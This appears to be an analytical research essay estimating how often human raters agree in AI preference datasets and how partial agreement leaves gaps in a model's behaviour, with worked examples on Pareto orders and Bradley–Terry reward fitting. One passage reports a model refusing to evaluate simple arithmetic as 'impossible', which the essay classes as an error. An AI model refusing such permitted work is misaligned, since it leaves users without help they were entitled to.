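The 95% figure is still weak evidence of near-unanimity in a wider population. The researchers were colleagues, and one may sometimes have deferred to the other. Another pair might also have agreed with each other but reached a different verdict.

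Individual raters' first judgments are unstable too. Dsouza and Kovatchev had raters judge the same material twice, once by choosing between two answers and once by scoring each answer separately. A rater's choice matched the preference implied by that rater's own scores only 60% of the time, about as often as two different raters made the same choice. The items on which raters strongly disagreed in one format overlapped by only about 25% with those in the other. So a contested comparison in one dataset might not have been contested if the researchers had asked the question differently.

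### A range for the near-unanimous share

The 2a − 1 limit assumes that raters always pick a side. When they can also call a tie, an upper limit on the unanimous share is the chance that two randomly drawn raters choose the same answer minus the chance that they choose opposite answers, averaged across comparisons. This difference is 100% on a unanimous comparison and at least zero on any other. Dividing the average by 0.81 gives the limit for the share of comparisons with at least 95% support.

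In the Anthropic sample, two raters chose opposite answers on 19% of comparisons and gave matching responses on 59%. The matches include comparisons where both raters had no preference. Since 20% of all votes were "no preference", these make up about 9% of comparisons, which leaves about 50% where both raters chose the same answer. That is 31 percentage points higher than the 19% where they chose opposite answers, so at most 38% of comparisons are near-unanimous.

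For the datasets that report only kappa, the same difference is roughly kappa multiplied by the share of votes that are not ties. This estimate treats a kappa that includes strength of preference as if it measured direction alone. That seems reasonable, since the two kinds of kappa were close in the Anthropic sample, at 0.43 and 0.40.

A dataset reaches its upper limit only if raters split evenly on every contested comparison, which is unlikely. A more realistic assumption is that support for an answer varies smoothly across comparisons. The estimates in the last column of the table below come from fitting a symmetric beta distribution to each dataset's agreement. This curve can place most comparisons near an even split or near full agreement.

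| Dataset | Same answer minus opposite answers | Upper limit on near-unanimous share | Estimate if support varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 44% | 54% | 21% |
| MultiPref | 20% | 24% | 1% |
| HelpSteer2 | At most 39% | 48% | At most 16% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, before cleaning | 49% | 60% | 27% |
| Anthropic sample | 31% | 38% | 8% |

The TL;DR majority shares give some support to the lower estimates. If 44% of comparisons were unanimous and raters split evenly on the rest, panels of seven or eight would have an average majority share of about 80%. The reported average is 84%, which fits better with most but not all raters agreeing on many comparisons. This calculation is rough because panel sizes vary and raters may have agreed more often on the summaries with repeat labels.

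A reasonable range for the near-unanimous share is 10% to 50%, and the lower half is more likely. This range applies to pairs of ordinary answers or summaries, judged once and without discussion by raters who have to choose. Pairwise agreement figures cannot rule out a share of zero, so the lower end depends on assuming that support varies smoothly from pair to pair.

How ties are counted has the largest effect on the estimate. If a comparison is near-unanimous only when at least 95% of all raters prefer the same answer, and a tie counts as not preferring it, the share of near-unanimous comparisons in MultiPref could be close to 1%. The share is much higher if researchers leave ties out or make raters choose. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 90% also raises the estimate, from 21% to 33% for TL;DR.

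Agreement can depend as much on which answers are compared as on who rates them. Raters will agree more when they compare a strong model's answers with a weak model's than when they compare two good answers from the same model. The near-unanimous share therefore describes a particular set of comparisons, and a developer could raise it by adding easy ones even if no one's preferences changed.

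## What people agree and disagree about

Raters probably disagree about at least half of the comparisons in ordinary preference datasets, but this matters only if they disagree about something important. A developer could flip a coin to settle a disagreement about the length of an answer and hardly anyone would suffer, but deciding the same way whether to explain how to hit a dog could leave a dog hurt.

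Near-unanimous judgments leave a gap when they allow more than one materially different answer. The gap is harmful if one of those answers could do serious harm that someone cannot easily avoid or undo, and harmless otherwise. The size of the split between raters does not determine whether a gap is harmful. An even split between two good poems is harmless, while a 90–10 vote on a medicine dose can leave open an answer that poisons someone.

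### Why raters split on ordinary answers

Raters diverged on 39% of comparisons in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. To find out what they disagreed about, Zhang and colleagues read 100 of these comparisons from each dataset, chosen at random, and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new comparisons from each dataset and could assign several causes to each one.

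| Kind of disagreement | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Taste | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Taste | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Error | False, broken or mistaken answers | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal, by reason | Safety | 16% | 0% |
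| Refusal, by reason | The model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal, by form | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal, by form | Both answers refuse | 20% | 0% |

Nearly all the percentages are even numbers, which suggests that they were calculated from the 50 pairs in each dataset. At that size, the 38% for length in MultiPref has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is not meaningfully different from the 44% in HelpSteer2. The researchers also had to infer each cause from the text, and they often disagreed about why the raters had disagreed (kappa was just under 0.6 for their complete lists of causes for a pair).

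People clearly disagree most often about style. Differences in length play a part in disagreements on about 15% of all MultiPref pairs (38% of the 39% on which people disagree) and 11% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Errors play a part in 5% or 6% of pairs in both datasets. Safety refusals play a part in about 6% of MultiPref pairs and none of the HelpSteer2 sample, probably in part because some of MultiPref's prompts come from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests. How often values conflict in a dataset therefore depends heavily on where its prompts come from.

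The ranking changes when only the strongest disagreements count. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that predicts a spread of scores to look for the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. These were the prompts whose answers were likely to get both the lowest and the highest score. Of the top 50, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were unclear requests. These results are predictions rather than human votes, but they suggest that disputes about refusing, a small part of ordinary disagreement, make up a large part of the strongest disagreement.

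### Two split votes

One of the unclear prompts in HelpSteer2 is a request for the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model describes itself in character as robust and scalable. In the other, it prints the line of text that a real server shows when it is ready for a command, then asks what to do next.

Raters who wanted a simulation would prefer the second answer, and raters who expected some role-play might prefer the first. Both groups understand the answers correctly but have different ideas of what the user wanted, which the user could clarify in one more message. If the prompt had said "I want to practice typing commands," nearly everyone would probably choose the simulated server. The disagreement is harmless because a wrong guess would waste one turn at most.

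In one MultiPref prompt, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects physical discipline, and the other begins to list acceptable methods. Zhang and colleagues classify this as a disagreement over safety, but raters could disagree for several reasons. Some may take "physically discipline" to mean hitting, while others may take it to mean tugging on the leash. They may disagree about whether such methods hurt animals or whether they work. They may also differ on how much an animal's pain matters, or on whether an assistant should challenge a question when the user only asked for a list.

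Some of these differences would disappear with more information. If everyone knew that the listed methods were painless, most objections to the second answer would no longer apply. If everyone knew they were painful, some owners might still want the list, and the remaining disagreement would be about values.

The possible harms are also unequal. If the model gives the list and its critics are right, an animal gets hurt, whereas if the model refuses and the critics are wrong, the owner misses some advice and perhaps feels lectured. This difference is harmful because the animal can't ask for a different answer, but it has limits, since nearly everyone would presumably reject an answer that recommended beating a dog with a stick.

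### When leaving a comparison open does harm

The list of ten causes omits indifference because Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs on which every vote was a tie or a slight preference. Indifference must be fairly common, because MultiPref's two experts disagree on 50.1% of pairs but only 39% of pairs diverge, so the raters differed more mildly on at least 11%. A few of those votes may be non-attitudes, meaning answers given only because the task required one.

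When people value several answers equally, choosing any one of them doesn't harm the person who receives it, but consistently choosing the same one can harm others. If two brands of running shoe are equally good and buyers don't care which they get, a model that always recommends the same brand could take a lot of business from the other company.

Unclear requests are mostly harmless because, as in the PostgreSQL example, the user notices the misunderstanding and corrects it. They are more dangerous when the user can't tell that the model guessed wrong. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol is safe without mentioning that it is for a toddler. An answer with the adult dose looks complete, and the parent may act on it. More votes on that pair would not help much, but an answer that asks for the patient's age and weight would, and nearly everyone would probably prefer it once they saw the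 danger.

Differences of taste are the most common kind of disagreement, and leaving them unresolved usually does little harm. One MultiPref pair contains two recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and a user would lose little by getting either one. The long answer about necklaces has 303 more words than the short one, so it takes about 75 seconds longer to read at 240 words a minute. Across a million such questions, that would add about 21,000 hours of reading, although any user could ask for a shorter answer. Differences over technical level can matter more, because a patient who receives an explanation of a drug's side effects written for doctors may miss the warning that applies to them.

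Errors are different because one of the answers is wrong however raters vote. In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user asks about an algorithm for finding a generator, a number whose powers produce every element of a certain mathematical group. One answer wrongly offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. Raters probably miss errors more often than they disagree about how much the errors matter, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a rater's judgment of correctness almost perfectly matched their judgment of overall quality. How much harm a missed error does depends on how people use the answer. A student might waste an hour on the wrong algorithm, but a balcony could collapse if an engineer relies on a wrong load limit.

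Some refusals are errors too. One MultiPref prompt contains the expression three times nine minus seven, written in a mix of words, digits and symbols. One model answered that it was impossible to evaluate, although most people could work out that the result is 20.

When raters' values conflict, they care about what other people receive. Someone who thinks hitting animals is wrong will object to a model that teaches a stranger to do it, while someone who likes short answers has no reason to object if a stranger gets a long one. Disagreements about values are more often harmful than disagreements about preferences, because the harm tends to fall on third parties outside the conversation. They can also be harmless. Two people may disagree deeply about whether it is rude to open a letter with a first name, but either form has little effect on anyone.

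### How people rate harmful requests

Conflicts of values are a small part of ordinary preference data, so Li and colleagues looked for them deliberately. For PluriHarms, they took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model rewrite each one at 11 levels, from 0.0 for plainly harmless to 1.0 for plainly harmful. Their instructions to the model included an example about lock picking. At the lowest level, a user asks how a common type of lock works. In the middle, the user asks how to open a simple lock with household items. At the highest level, the user asks how to get into a house quickly and quietly without leaving a trace.

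The researchers selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of each from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant would answer helpfully and accurately. The ratings rose with the assigned levels, with a rank correlation of 0.59. People disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive prompts, which could have come from a researcher or from someone in danger, asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

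Li and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from the raters' traits. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation. Allowing the traits to interact, so that politics could matter more for people with a lot of experience of online abuse, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Requests that involved children, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, and those with psychological or social harms got lower ones. The researchers point out that traits could never have explained much, because most of the variation lies between prompts.

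Individuals' ratings were more predictable than their traits suggest. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 points when it was given the group's average ratings. Some of the improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale, since two people with the same opinion may give ratings of 80 and 60. Still, people seem to differ in ways that a panel balanced by age, education and politics could easily miss.

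### Why the rate of disagreement doesn't carry over

The PluriHarms prompts are a poor guide to how often people disagree about ordinary requests, because the researchers chose them to provoke disagreement. The researchers aimed to take 79% of the prompts from levels 0.4 to 0.8, where ratings varied most. If they had spread the prompts evenly over the 11 levels, 45% would have fallen in that range, and the share among real requests is surely far lower.

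Suppose that 70% of prompts at those levels are contested and 5% of all others are. About 56% of the prompts in PluriHarms would then be contested. If only 2% of the prompts in ordinary use are at those levels, about 6% of ordinary prompts would be contested, even though people judge each kind of prompt the same way in both cases.

People also rated requests rather than comparing pairs of answers. Two people who rate a request 40 and 60 may want the same careful reply, while two who both rate it 50 may disagree about whether the model should refuse or answer with a warning.

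A similar caution applies to DICES, a collection of safety ratings described in *DICES Dataset* (2023). Its conversations come from people trying to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the project, 123 raters judged 350 conversations. According to AIhub, a website that covers AI research, the votes for "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly equal in around 20% of cases. The other 80% may include many votes of 70 to 30, so people did not necessarily agree on those cases.

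The wording of the question probably increased disagreement, because raters had to decide whether a reply was unsafe for any reason, including bias and misinformation. *SimBench* (2025) reprints an example in which a user has told the chatbot that they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it. Most readers would probably see a polite remark, but a rater who suspected that the user was in trouble could see a failure to help.

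AIhub also reports that raters of different ages, genders, races and countries judged safety differently, and that the researchers could detect this only because their panels were so large. This is compatible with the weak effect of traits in PluriHarms, because a large panel can reveal small but real differences between groups. Experts do not simply resolve such disagreements. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) studied safety labels from both ordinary raters and trust-and-safety experts. They proposed interpreting the experts' labels in light of the crowd's disagreement instead of treating the experts as correct.

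### How much common sense people share

Studies of common sense start with statements that somebody thought obvious. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, collected 4,407 of them from news stories, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, AI databases and members of the public. They asked 2,046 people in the United States to judge 50 statements each, which gave about 23 judgments per statement. Participants said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would.

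The researchers calculated two quantities for each statement from these answers. Consensus is 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the fraction of people who agree, so it runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Awareness is the fraction who correctly predict the majority's view. The statement's overall score is the square root of their product. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) gives the example "Experience is imperative to run a country." Of 22 people, 19 agreed and 21 expected others to agree, so consensus is 0.73, awareness is 0.95 and the overall score is 0.83.

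According to *Common sense is not actually very common*, a report in The Economist, about 44% of the statements counted as common sense for at least 75% of people, and only 6.6% for everyone. These thresholds probably refer to the overall score, which is how Liu (2024) describes them in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides on the study. If so, the 44% are statements with a score of at least 0.75, which requires at least 78% of people to be on the same side, and the 6.6% are statements on which all the raters agreed and correctly predicted the majority.

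The share of statements with at least 95% support is probably higher than 6.6%, because a statement with exactly 95% support has only a 31% chance of getting the same answer from all 23 raters, even before the requirement about predictions is applied.

The statements with the widest agreement are mostly plain factual claims. The Economist's examples include "triangles have three sides" and the practical advice to avoid close contact with people who are ill. Nguyen and colleagues found that factual statements scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. Statements about the physical world also scored higher than those about society, and literal statements scored higher than figures of speech. Only 12 of 21 people in their study agreed with the aphorism "Eighty percent of success is showing up." Science and technology ranked near the top among subjects, and philosophy ranked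 near the bottom.

People are also better at predicting agreement on some subjects than on others. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a page from the research group behind the study, reports that participants judged agreement on technical statements almost perfectly but overestimated it on religious ones. A developer who relies on intuition to choose near-unanimous comparisons could also overestimate agreement.

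Agreement on each statement does not mean that the same people agree on all of them. Whiting and Watts looked for groups whose members gave identical responses to many statements. They examined 50 statements and used a statistical model to fill in the answers that people had not given. According to Liu's summary, the largest group that shared its views on a quarter of the statements contained about 8% of people. For half of the statements, the figure was close to zero. The researchers consider even these figures too high, because their model tended to overestimate agreement.

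Suppose 95% of people side with the majority on each of 50 comparisons, and their votes on different comparisons are unrelated. Only about 8% of people would side with the majority all 50 times. Even a model that follows near-unanimous judgments exactly would eventually give nearly everyone an answer they disagree with.

### Agreement across regions and countries

Whiting and Watts found that age, education and politics made little difference to a person's common sense, but all their participants lived in one country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) compared how people in five regions of India answered 515 questions about everyday life. Within each region, there was a consensus on between 54% and 69% of the questions. All five regions had a consensus on 132 questions, and they agreed with each other on 52 of those, or 10% of the full set.

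Agreement was most common on traffic and transport, at 22.6% of questions, and least common on festivals and rituals, at 1.8%. The study attributes the agreement about traffic to national standards. People may all agree on which side of the road to drive on, but only because a law requires it, and their answer would be dangerous in a country with the opposite rule. So near-unanimous agreement sometimes reflects a local convention that a model should not apply everywhere.

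In a much larger dataset, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviors are in each of ten situations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested language models against these ratings and reports the result in its title. On average, 70% of each society's participants were students, so the survey may not capture how far whole populations differ. But if models underestimate cultural variation, developers who ask a model which norms everyone shares will get a list that is too long.

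### Agreement on clear harms

PluriHarms seems to support the simple rule that people agree about clear harms and disagree about the rest. The researchers added six check prompts to the 150 prompts in the study. Three were plainly harmful, including a request for skyscrapers that would be easy to destroy with a car bomb, and their ratings averaged 92 out of 100. The other three were plainly harmless, such as a request for help with a résumé, and their ratings averaged 7.

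An average of 92 means that at most 16% of the ratings could have been 50 or lower, and an average of 7 means that at most about 13% could have been 50 or higher. The true shares are probably much smaller, and may well be under 5%, but the averages alone are not enough to show near-unanimity. Li and colleagues had also removed eight participants who failed attention checks, which would tend to make the remaining ratings more uniform.

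The rule is wrong about "the rest". People agree about résumés and triangles as well as car bombs, so a more accurate rule would be that they agree on clear cases of any kind and disagree on those in between. That can easily become circular if a clear case just means one that people agree on. PluriHarms partly avoids this problem because a language model assigned the levels before anyone rated the prompts. People still disagreed about requests well up the scale, as high as level 0.8. Only about nine of the 150 prompts were meant to come from levels 0.0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0 combined, so there is little evidence about the two ends.

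What seems clear to one person may not seem clear to everyone, or may not seem clear for long. Liu quotes a list of common-sense beliefs by the 18th-century philosopher James Beattie. It includes the beliefs that things equal to the same thing are equal to one another and that people should be punished for ingratitude. Few people today would put the second on such a list.

People can also agree less about a moral principle than about the cases it covers. The Economist gives "all human beings are created equal" as an example of an abstract claim that fewer people accepted as common sense. Someone could reject that sentence as a description of how people are born and still oppose every form of discrimination. Low agreement on a principle is therefore weak evidence that people would disagree about a particular pair of answers.

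Many of the splits in the middle may be disagreements about facts rather than values. Everyone who rated the question about self-harm may have wanted to prevent self-harm but disagreed about who was likely to ask and what that person would do with the answer. If raters learned that the user was a nurse writing a safety policy, their ratings might converge, which would show that they had been disagreeing about facts. Li and colleagues did not vary who was asking, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

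People who agree that a request is harmful may still disagree about the reply. In the MultiPref sample, raters disagreed about which of two refusals was better in 20% of the diverging pairs, and about whether to comply or refuse in only 5%. In one such pair, the user asks why Latinos are privileged. One reply is that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other is an apology and a correction of the assumption.

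Those two replies differ mostly in tone, but some refusals differ in substance. If a user writes about wanting to die, nearly everyone would reject a reply that encouraged suicide. They might disagree about whether the model should end the conversation after giving a crisis line number or keep talking. Their shared judgment rules out the worst reply but leaves open a choice that could affect whether the person gets help.

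## When agreed comparisons settle what a model says

The share of comparisons on which people agree can differ from the share of a model's behavior that their agreement settles. A model has to give one answer to each prompt, so agreement settles its behavior only if it singles out one answer, or several that differ only in wording. An answer is undominated if there is no other available answer that people near-unanimously prefer to it. A prompt with two materially different undominated answers has a gap, even if people agree on all its other comparisons.

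### Two sets of rankings

Suppose three raters make up the whole population, so only a 3–0 vote is near-unanimous. A user has written about wanting to die, and there are four possible replies:

- A gives a crisis line number and keeps talking.
- B keeps talking but gives no number.
- C gives the number and ends the conversation.
- D encourages suicide.

The raters rank them, from best to worst, ABCD, ACBD and CABD. On another prompt, about the capital of France, A is "Paris", B is "Lyon", C is a question about Germany and D is a refusal. The same raters rank these ABCD, ACDB and ADBC.

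| Pair | Votes on the crisis replies | Votes on the capital of France |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| A against C | 2–1 | 3–0 |
| A against D | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| B against C | 1–2 | 2–1 |
| B against D | 3–0 | 1–2 |
| C against D | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| Unanimous pairs | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Undominated answers | A and C | A |

The raters agree on more of the crisis pairs than of the pairs about the capital of France, but their agreement does not settle whether the model should stay in the conversation during a crisis. They disagree about which bad answer to the France question is least bad, but the ranking of bad answers does not affect a model that answers "Paris".

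The mismatch can be much larger with more answers. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs. If everyone prefers one answer to each of the other 99, those 99 pairs are enough to determine the best answer, although they are only 2% of the total. But if raters agreed on 4,949 pairs and split over the two best answers, both would remain undominated.

Preference datasets suggest that between 10% and 50% of comparisons are near-unanimous. If raters agreed on 30% of the pairs among 100 answers, between one and 83 answers could be undominated. The upper limit is 83 because raters must split on every pair of undominated answers, and they split on only 3,465 pairs. Eighty-three answers form 3,403 pairs, but 84 form 3,486, which is too many.

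### The order that unanimity leaves

The Pareto order, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, ranks one answer above another when every rater prefers it, and leaves all other pairs unranked. It is the intersection of the raters' rankings, meaning the set of pairs that every rater puts in the same order. The economist Amartya Sen used such intersections to study decisions without full agreement. For the crisis replies, the Pareto order puts A above B, and A, B and C above D, but leaves C unranked against A and B.

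This order is partial but consistent. If everyone prefers A to B and B to D, everyone must prefer A to D. Researchers can work out the order from vote shares alone, without knowing who cast which vote. Halpern and colleagues note in their work on pairwise calibration that many mixtures of rankings can produce the same vote shares, but each of those mixtures has the same unanimous pairs.

Leaving a pair unranked is different from calling it a tie. The Pareto extension rule, which Sen studied, treats the two options in every split pair as equally good. It would make A equal to C and C equal to B, even though everyone prefers A to B.

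An incomplete order also avoids part of a problem identified by Kenneth Arrow. He proved that if a rule combines people's rankings of three or more options into a complete ranking, respects unanimity, and decides each pair only by the votes on that pair, it must make one person a dictator. Weymark's *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* drops the requirement that the combined ranking be complete. Some group's unanimous preferences must then always prevail, and the rule leaves a pair unranked when the group's members disagree about it. The group can include everyone, which gives the Pareto order.

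Under a 95% threshold, unlike full unanimity, every answer can be dominated by another. Suppose there are 20 answers and 20 equal groups of raters. The first group ranks the answers from 1 to 20, and each later group moves the previous group's top answer to the bottom. Then 19 of the 20 groups prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 19 prefer answer 2 to answer 3, and so on, but 19 also prefer answer 20 to answer 1. Each answer therefore loses to another by 95% to 5%.

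With fewer than 20 answers, no such cycle can have 95% agreement on every step, because each rater must reject at least one step. MacIver (2017) notes that no supermajority threshold prevents cycles in general. He also cites a result by Yves Balasko and Hervé Crès that cycles quickly become improbable above a threshold of about 54% if the mix of rankings is random. Cycles are probably a minor problem for small sets of answers, where the Pareto order is a good approximation.

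### What random rankings would leave

If n raters ranked answers independently and at random, they would still all agree on 2^(1−n) of the pairs. This is the panel unanimity formula with a majority share of 50%.

Suppose there are two raters and the answers are listed in one rater's order. The answer in place j is undominated if the other rater prefers it to all the answers above it, which has a chance of 1/j. The expected number of undominated answers among 100 is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or 5.19. With a third rater, the chance for place j becomes (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j)/j, which is the average share of j answers that are undominated with two raters. The expected number among 100 is then 14.27.

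*The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games* (O'Neill, 1981) studies the same problem for players bargaining over a set of outcomes. *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives a recursion that extends the calculation to any number of raters.

| Raters | Unanimous pairs | Undominated answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
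| 2 | 50% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 25% | 14.3 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 27.9 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 43.9 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 93.8 |

Jacobovic and Zuk show that, as the number of answers grows, the change from few undominated answers to nearly all happens when the number of raters is close to the natural logarithm of the number of answers. For 100 answers, that is about 4.6 raters. If a whole population ranked the answers at random, practically all would be undominated, so any narrowing has to come from what people have in common.

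Real rankings are more alike than random ones. Two labelers agreed on about 72% of TL;DR summary comparisons, while chance would give 50%. Suppose that 90 of the 100 answers contain an obvious error, that everyone prefers any sound answer to any flawed one, and that rankings are otherwise random. Only the ten sound answers can then be undominated. Compared with fully random rankings, the expected number of undominated answers falls from 14.3 to 5.1 with three raters, and from 93.8 to just under ten with ten raters.

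The example also suggests that the narrowing might stop once people have rejected the flawed answers, because those that remain may differ mainly in length or tone, and raters may have opposite tastes. In *Multivariate records based on dominance*, Hwang and Tsai (2010) analyze random points whose coordinates tend to move in opposite directions. If the coordinates are two raters' scores, their formula gives about 17 undominated answers out of 100, compared with five for independent scores. If one rater always prefers the shorter answer and the other always prefers the longer one, all 100 are undominated. Real rankings should usually leave fewer undominated answers than random ones, but that may be because people agree on what is bad, not on what is best.

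### An order without sizes

Even when everyone agrees which of two answers is better, their votes don't show how much better it is. Bradley–Terry training on a unanimous label alone keeps widening the difference between the two answers' scores indefinitely.

Contested votes keep the scores finite. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the exact condition for finite scores, which dates from a 1957 paper by Ford. For every way of dividing the answers into two groups, each group must contain an answer that beats some answer in the other group at least once. Reply D never wins a vote, so its best-fitting score is infinitely far below the rest.

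The other three crisis replies meet the condition, because A beats B, B beats C in one vote, and C beats A in one vote. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to their votes places A about 1.15 above C, and C about 1.15 above B. The model predicts that A will beat B 91% of the time, although A won all three of their votes. A larger difference between A and B would make the single votes for C over A and for B over C too improbable. The size of an agreed difference therefore depends on the contested votes on other pairs.

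The size of the score difference matters because the trained model's probability for an answer depends on e^(βr), where r is the answer's score. Suppose β is 1 and the starting model writes reply D 1% of the time and reply A 99% of the time. A score difference of 3 cuts D to about one reply in 2,000, while a difference of 10 cuts it to about one in two million. Both differences are consistent with a unanimous vote for A over D. A unanimous vote against a spelling mistake would produce the same label, so something else has to determine how strongly training suppresses each answer, such as when training stops or how heavily it penalizes large scores.

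### When training reverses an agreed order

Training can also get the agreed order wrong. Bradley–Terry training on full vote shares would respect every unanimous preference if the reward model could give each answer its own score and raters compared all pairs equally often. In practice, a reward model computes scores from features that many answers share. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting model can rank B above A even though every rater prefers A. This can happen even when, for each rater, some choice of weights would reproduce that rater's ranking exactly.

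The problem extends beyond the Bradley–Terry formula. Ge and colleagues show that any method that chooses the weights using only the majority winner of each pair must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. They also designed a voting rule that avoids the problem by putting unanimous preferences first.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a case that needs only one rater. The rater gives courtesy a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 0.1. Answer X is as courteous as Y and has one more unit of detail. Answer Z has 0.01 more units of courtesy than Y and 0.01 fewer of detail. The rater therefore ranks X first, Z second and Y third.

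If the total size of the reward model's weights is limited, the best fit puts almost all the weight on detail, because two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in detail. It therefore ranks Y above Z, even though the only rater preferred Z. With several raters, no explicit limit is necessary, because their disagreements penalize large score differences and restrict the weights in a similar way.

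Hollender and Kraiczy found that more flexible reward models can fail too, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width. They constructed these cases, which don't show how often the much larger reward models that developers use reverse a unanimous preference. They also found a partial remedy for reward models that are weighted sums of features. Under certain assumptions, training respects unanimity, even on pairs that no one has compared, if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the differences between answers are equally large.

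### Answers that no one compares

Whether an answer is undominated depends on which other answers are available. If the model produces only two answers to the parent's question about paracetamol, both giving the adult dose, nearly everyone may prefer the clearer one, and that answer then counts as settled. Raters cannot choose an answer that asks for the patient's age and weight if the model never writes one.

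Rare answers are easy to miss. An answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.4% to 0.9% chance of appearing among the four to nine answers per prompt used for InstructGPT. Developers would need 693 samples, which form about 240,000 pairs, for a 50% chance of seeing it at least once. They would need more if the samples tended to resemble one another.

Sampling more answers can leave the model with more to choose from. If three raters rank ten answers at random, an average of 5.1 are undominated, meaning that no other answer is ranked higher by all three raters. With 100 answers, the average rises to 14.3, though the undominated share falls from about half to a seventh.

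The Pareto order ranks two answers that no one has compared only if a chain of agreed comparisons leads from one to the other. If everyone prefers a new answer to A and A to B, the new answer ranks above B without a direct comparison. But if everyone prefers A to both the new answer and B, those comparisons don't determine whether the new answer ranks above B.

### Agreement about kinds of answers

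Developers often want to compare kinds of answers, such as those that endorse a user's false belief and those that correct it. Shapira and colleagues prove that people can prefer one kind by any margin short of unanimity, averaged over all pairs, while the reward model gives that kind a lower average score. This can happen even when the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

Their construction gives every correction a score of zero and divides the endorsements into two groups. Most endorsements beat corrections with probability p, but a small share α wins only with a tiny probability q. The average vote for endorsements and their average score are then:

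average vote = (1 − α)p + αq

average score = (1 − α) ln(p/(1 − p)) + α ln(q/(1 − q))

As q approaches zero, the average vote share hardly changes, but the average score falls without limit. Suppose 90% of endorsements win 80% of the votes against any correction, and the other 10% win one vote in a million. Endorsements get 72% of the votes on average, yet their average score is −0.13.

When votes are nearly unanimous, the result matters little in practice. If endorsements win 95% of the votes on average, a reversal requires the rare losses to have odds of about 10^47 to 1. In a population of eight billion, the most lopsided split short of unanimity is about eight billion to one, and at those odds a reversal is possible only if endorsements win less than about 84% of the votes on average. A unanimous loss could still cause a reversal at 95%, because its best-fitting score difference is infinite.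 But training would have to let the difference grow past 100.

A reversal is far more plausible if "95%" means that endorsements win 95% of pairs rather than 95% of votes. A few lopsided losses can then outweigh many narrow wins, as in the earlier example of an endorsement that won nine comparisons out of ten. Losses of 98 to 2 on 5% of pairs outweigh wins of 55 to 45 on the rest. This reversal seems desirable if the losing endorsements are dangerous falsehoods.

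A lower average score also does not guarantee that training will make endorsements rarer. Shapira and colleagues link the average to behavior only when optimization is weak, and show that a few high-scoring answers can reverse the effect when optimization is strong. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are endorsements, with the same 90–10 mix as above. At β = 0.01, endorsements become very slightly rarer. At β = 1, they rise to 78% despite their lower average score, because the endorsements people like gain far more than the disliked ones can lose.

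### Weighting the gaps

A count of agreed comparisons does not measure how much behavior is open, so a developer could instead count gaps, weighted by how often each one arises. Halpern and colleagues use a similar weighting to measure how well a set of reward models matches human vote shares. They average the error over prompts, weighted by how often they arise, and over pairs of answers sampled from the starting model. Common requests therefore have more influence than rare ones, but rare answers have little influence, even if they are dangerous. An answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts appears in only 0.2% of the pairs.

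Another option is to multiply each gap's frequency by the expected difference in harm between its worst and best undominated answers. Suppose that among a million requests, 100,000 have a gap over length, where the wrong choice wastes one minute. Another ten have a gap over a medicine dose, where the wrong choice has a one in ten chance of shortening someone's life by a year. Only 0.01% of the gaps concern doses, but they account for 84% of the expected time lost. If the chance of losing a year is one in 100, their share falls to 34%.

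These results depend on treating a year of life as equal to 525,600 wasted minutes. Many people would reject that exchange rate, but they can still agree on part of the ranking. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, follow Sen in arguing that partial orderings can lead to practical solutions without complete agreement, for instance in responding to a pandemic. By the same reasoning, a gap that arises more often and could do more harm than another comes first at any exchange rate. Developers need an exchange rate only for pairs such as length and medicine doses, where one gap is more common and the other more dangerous.

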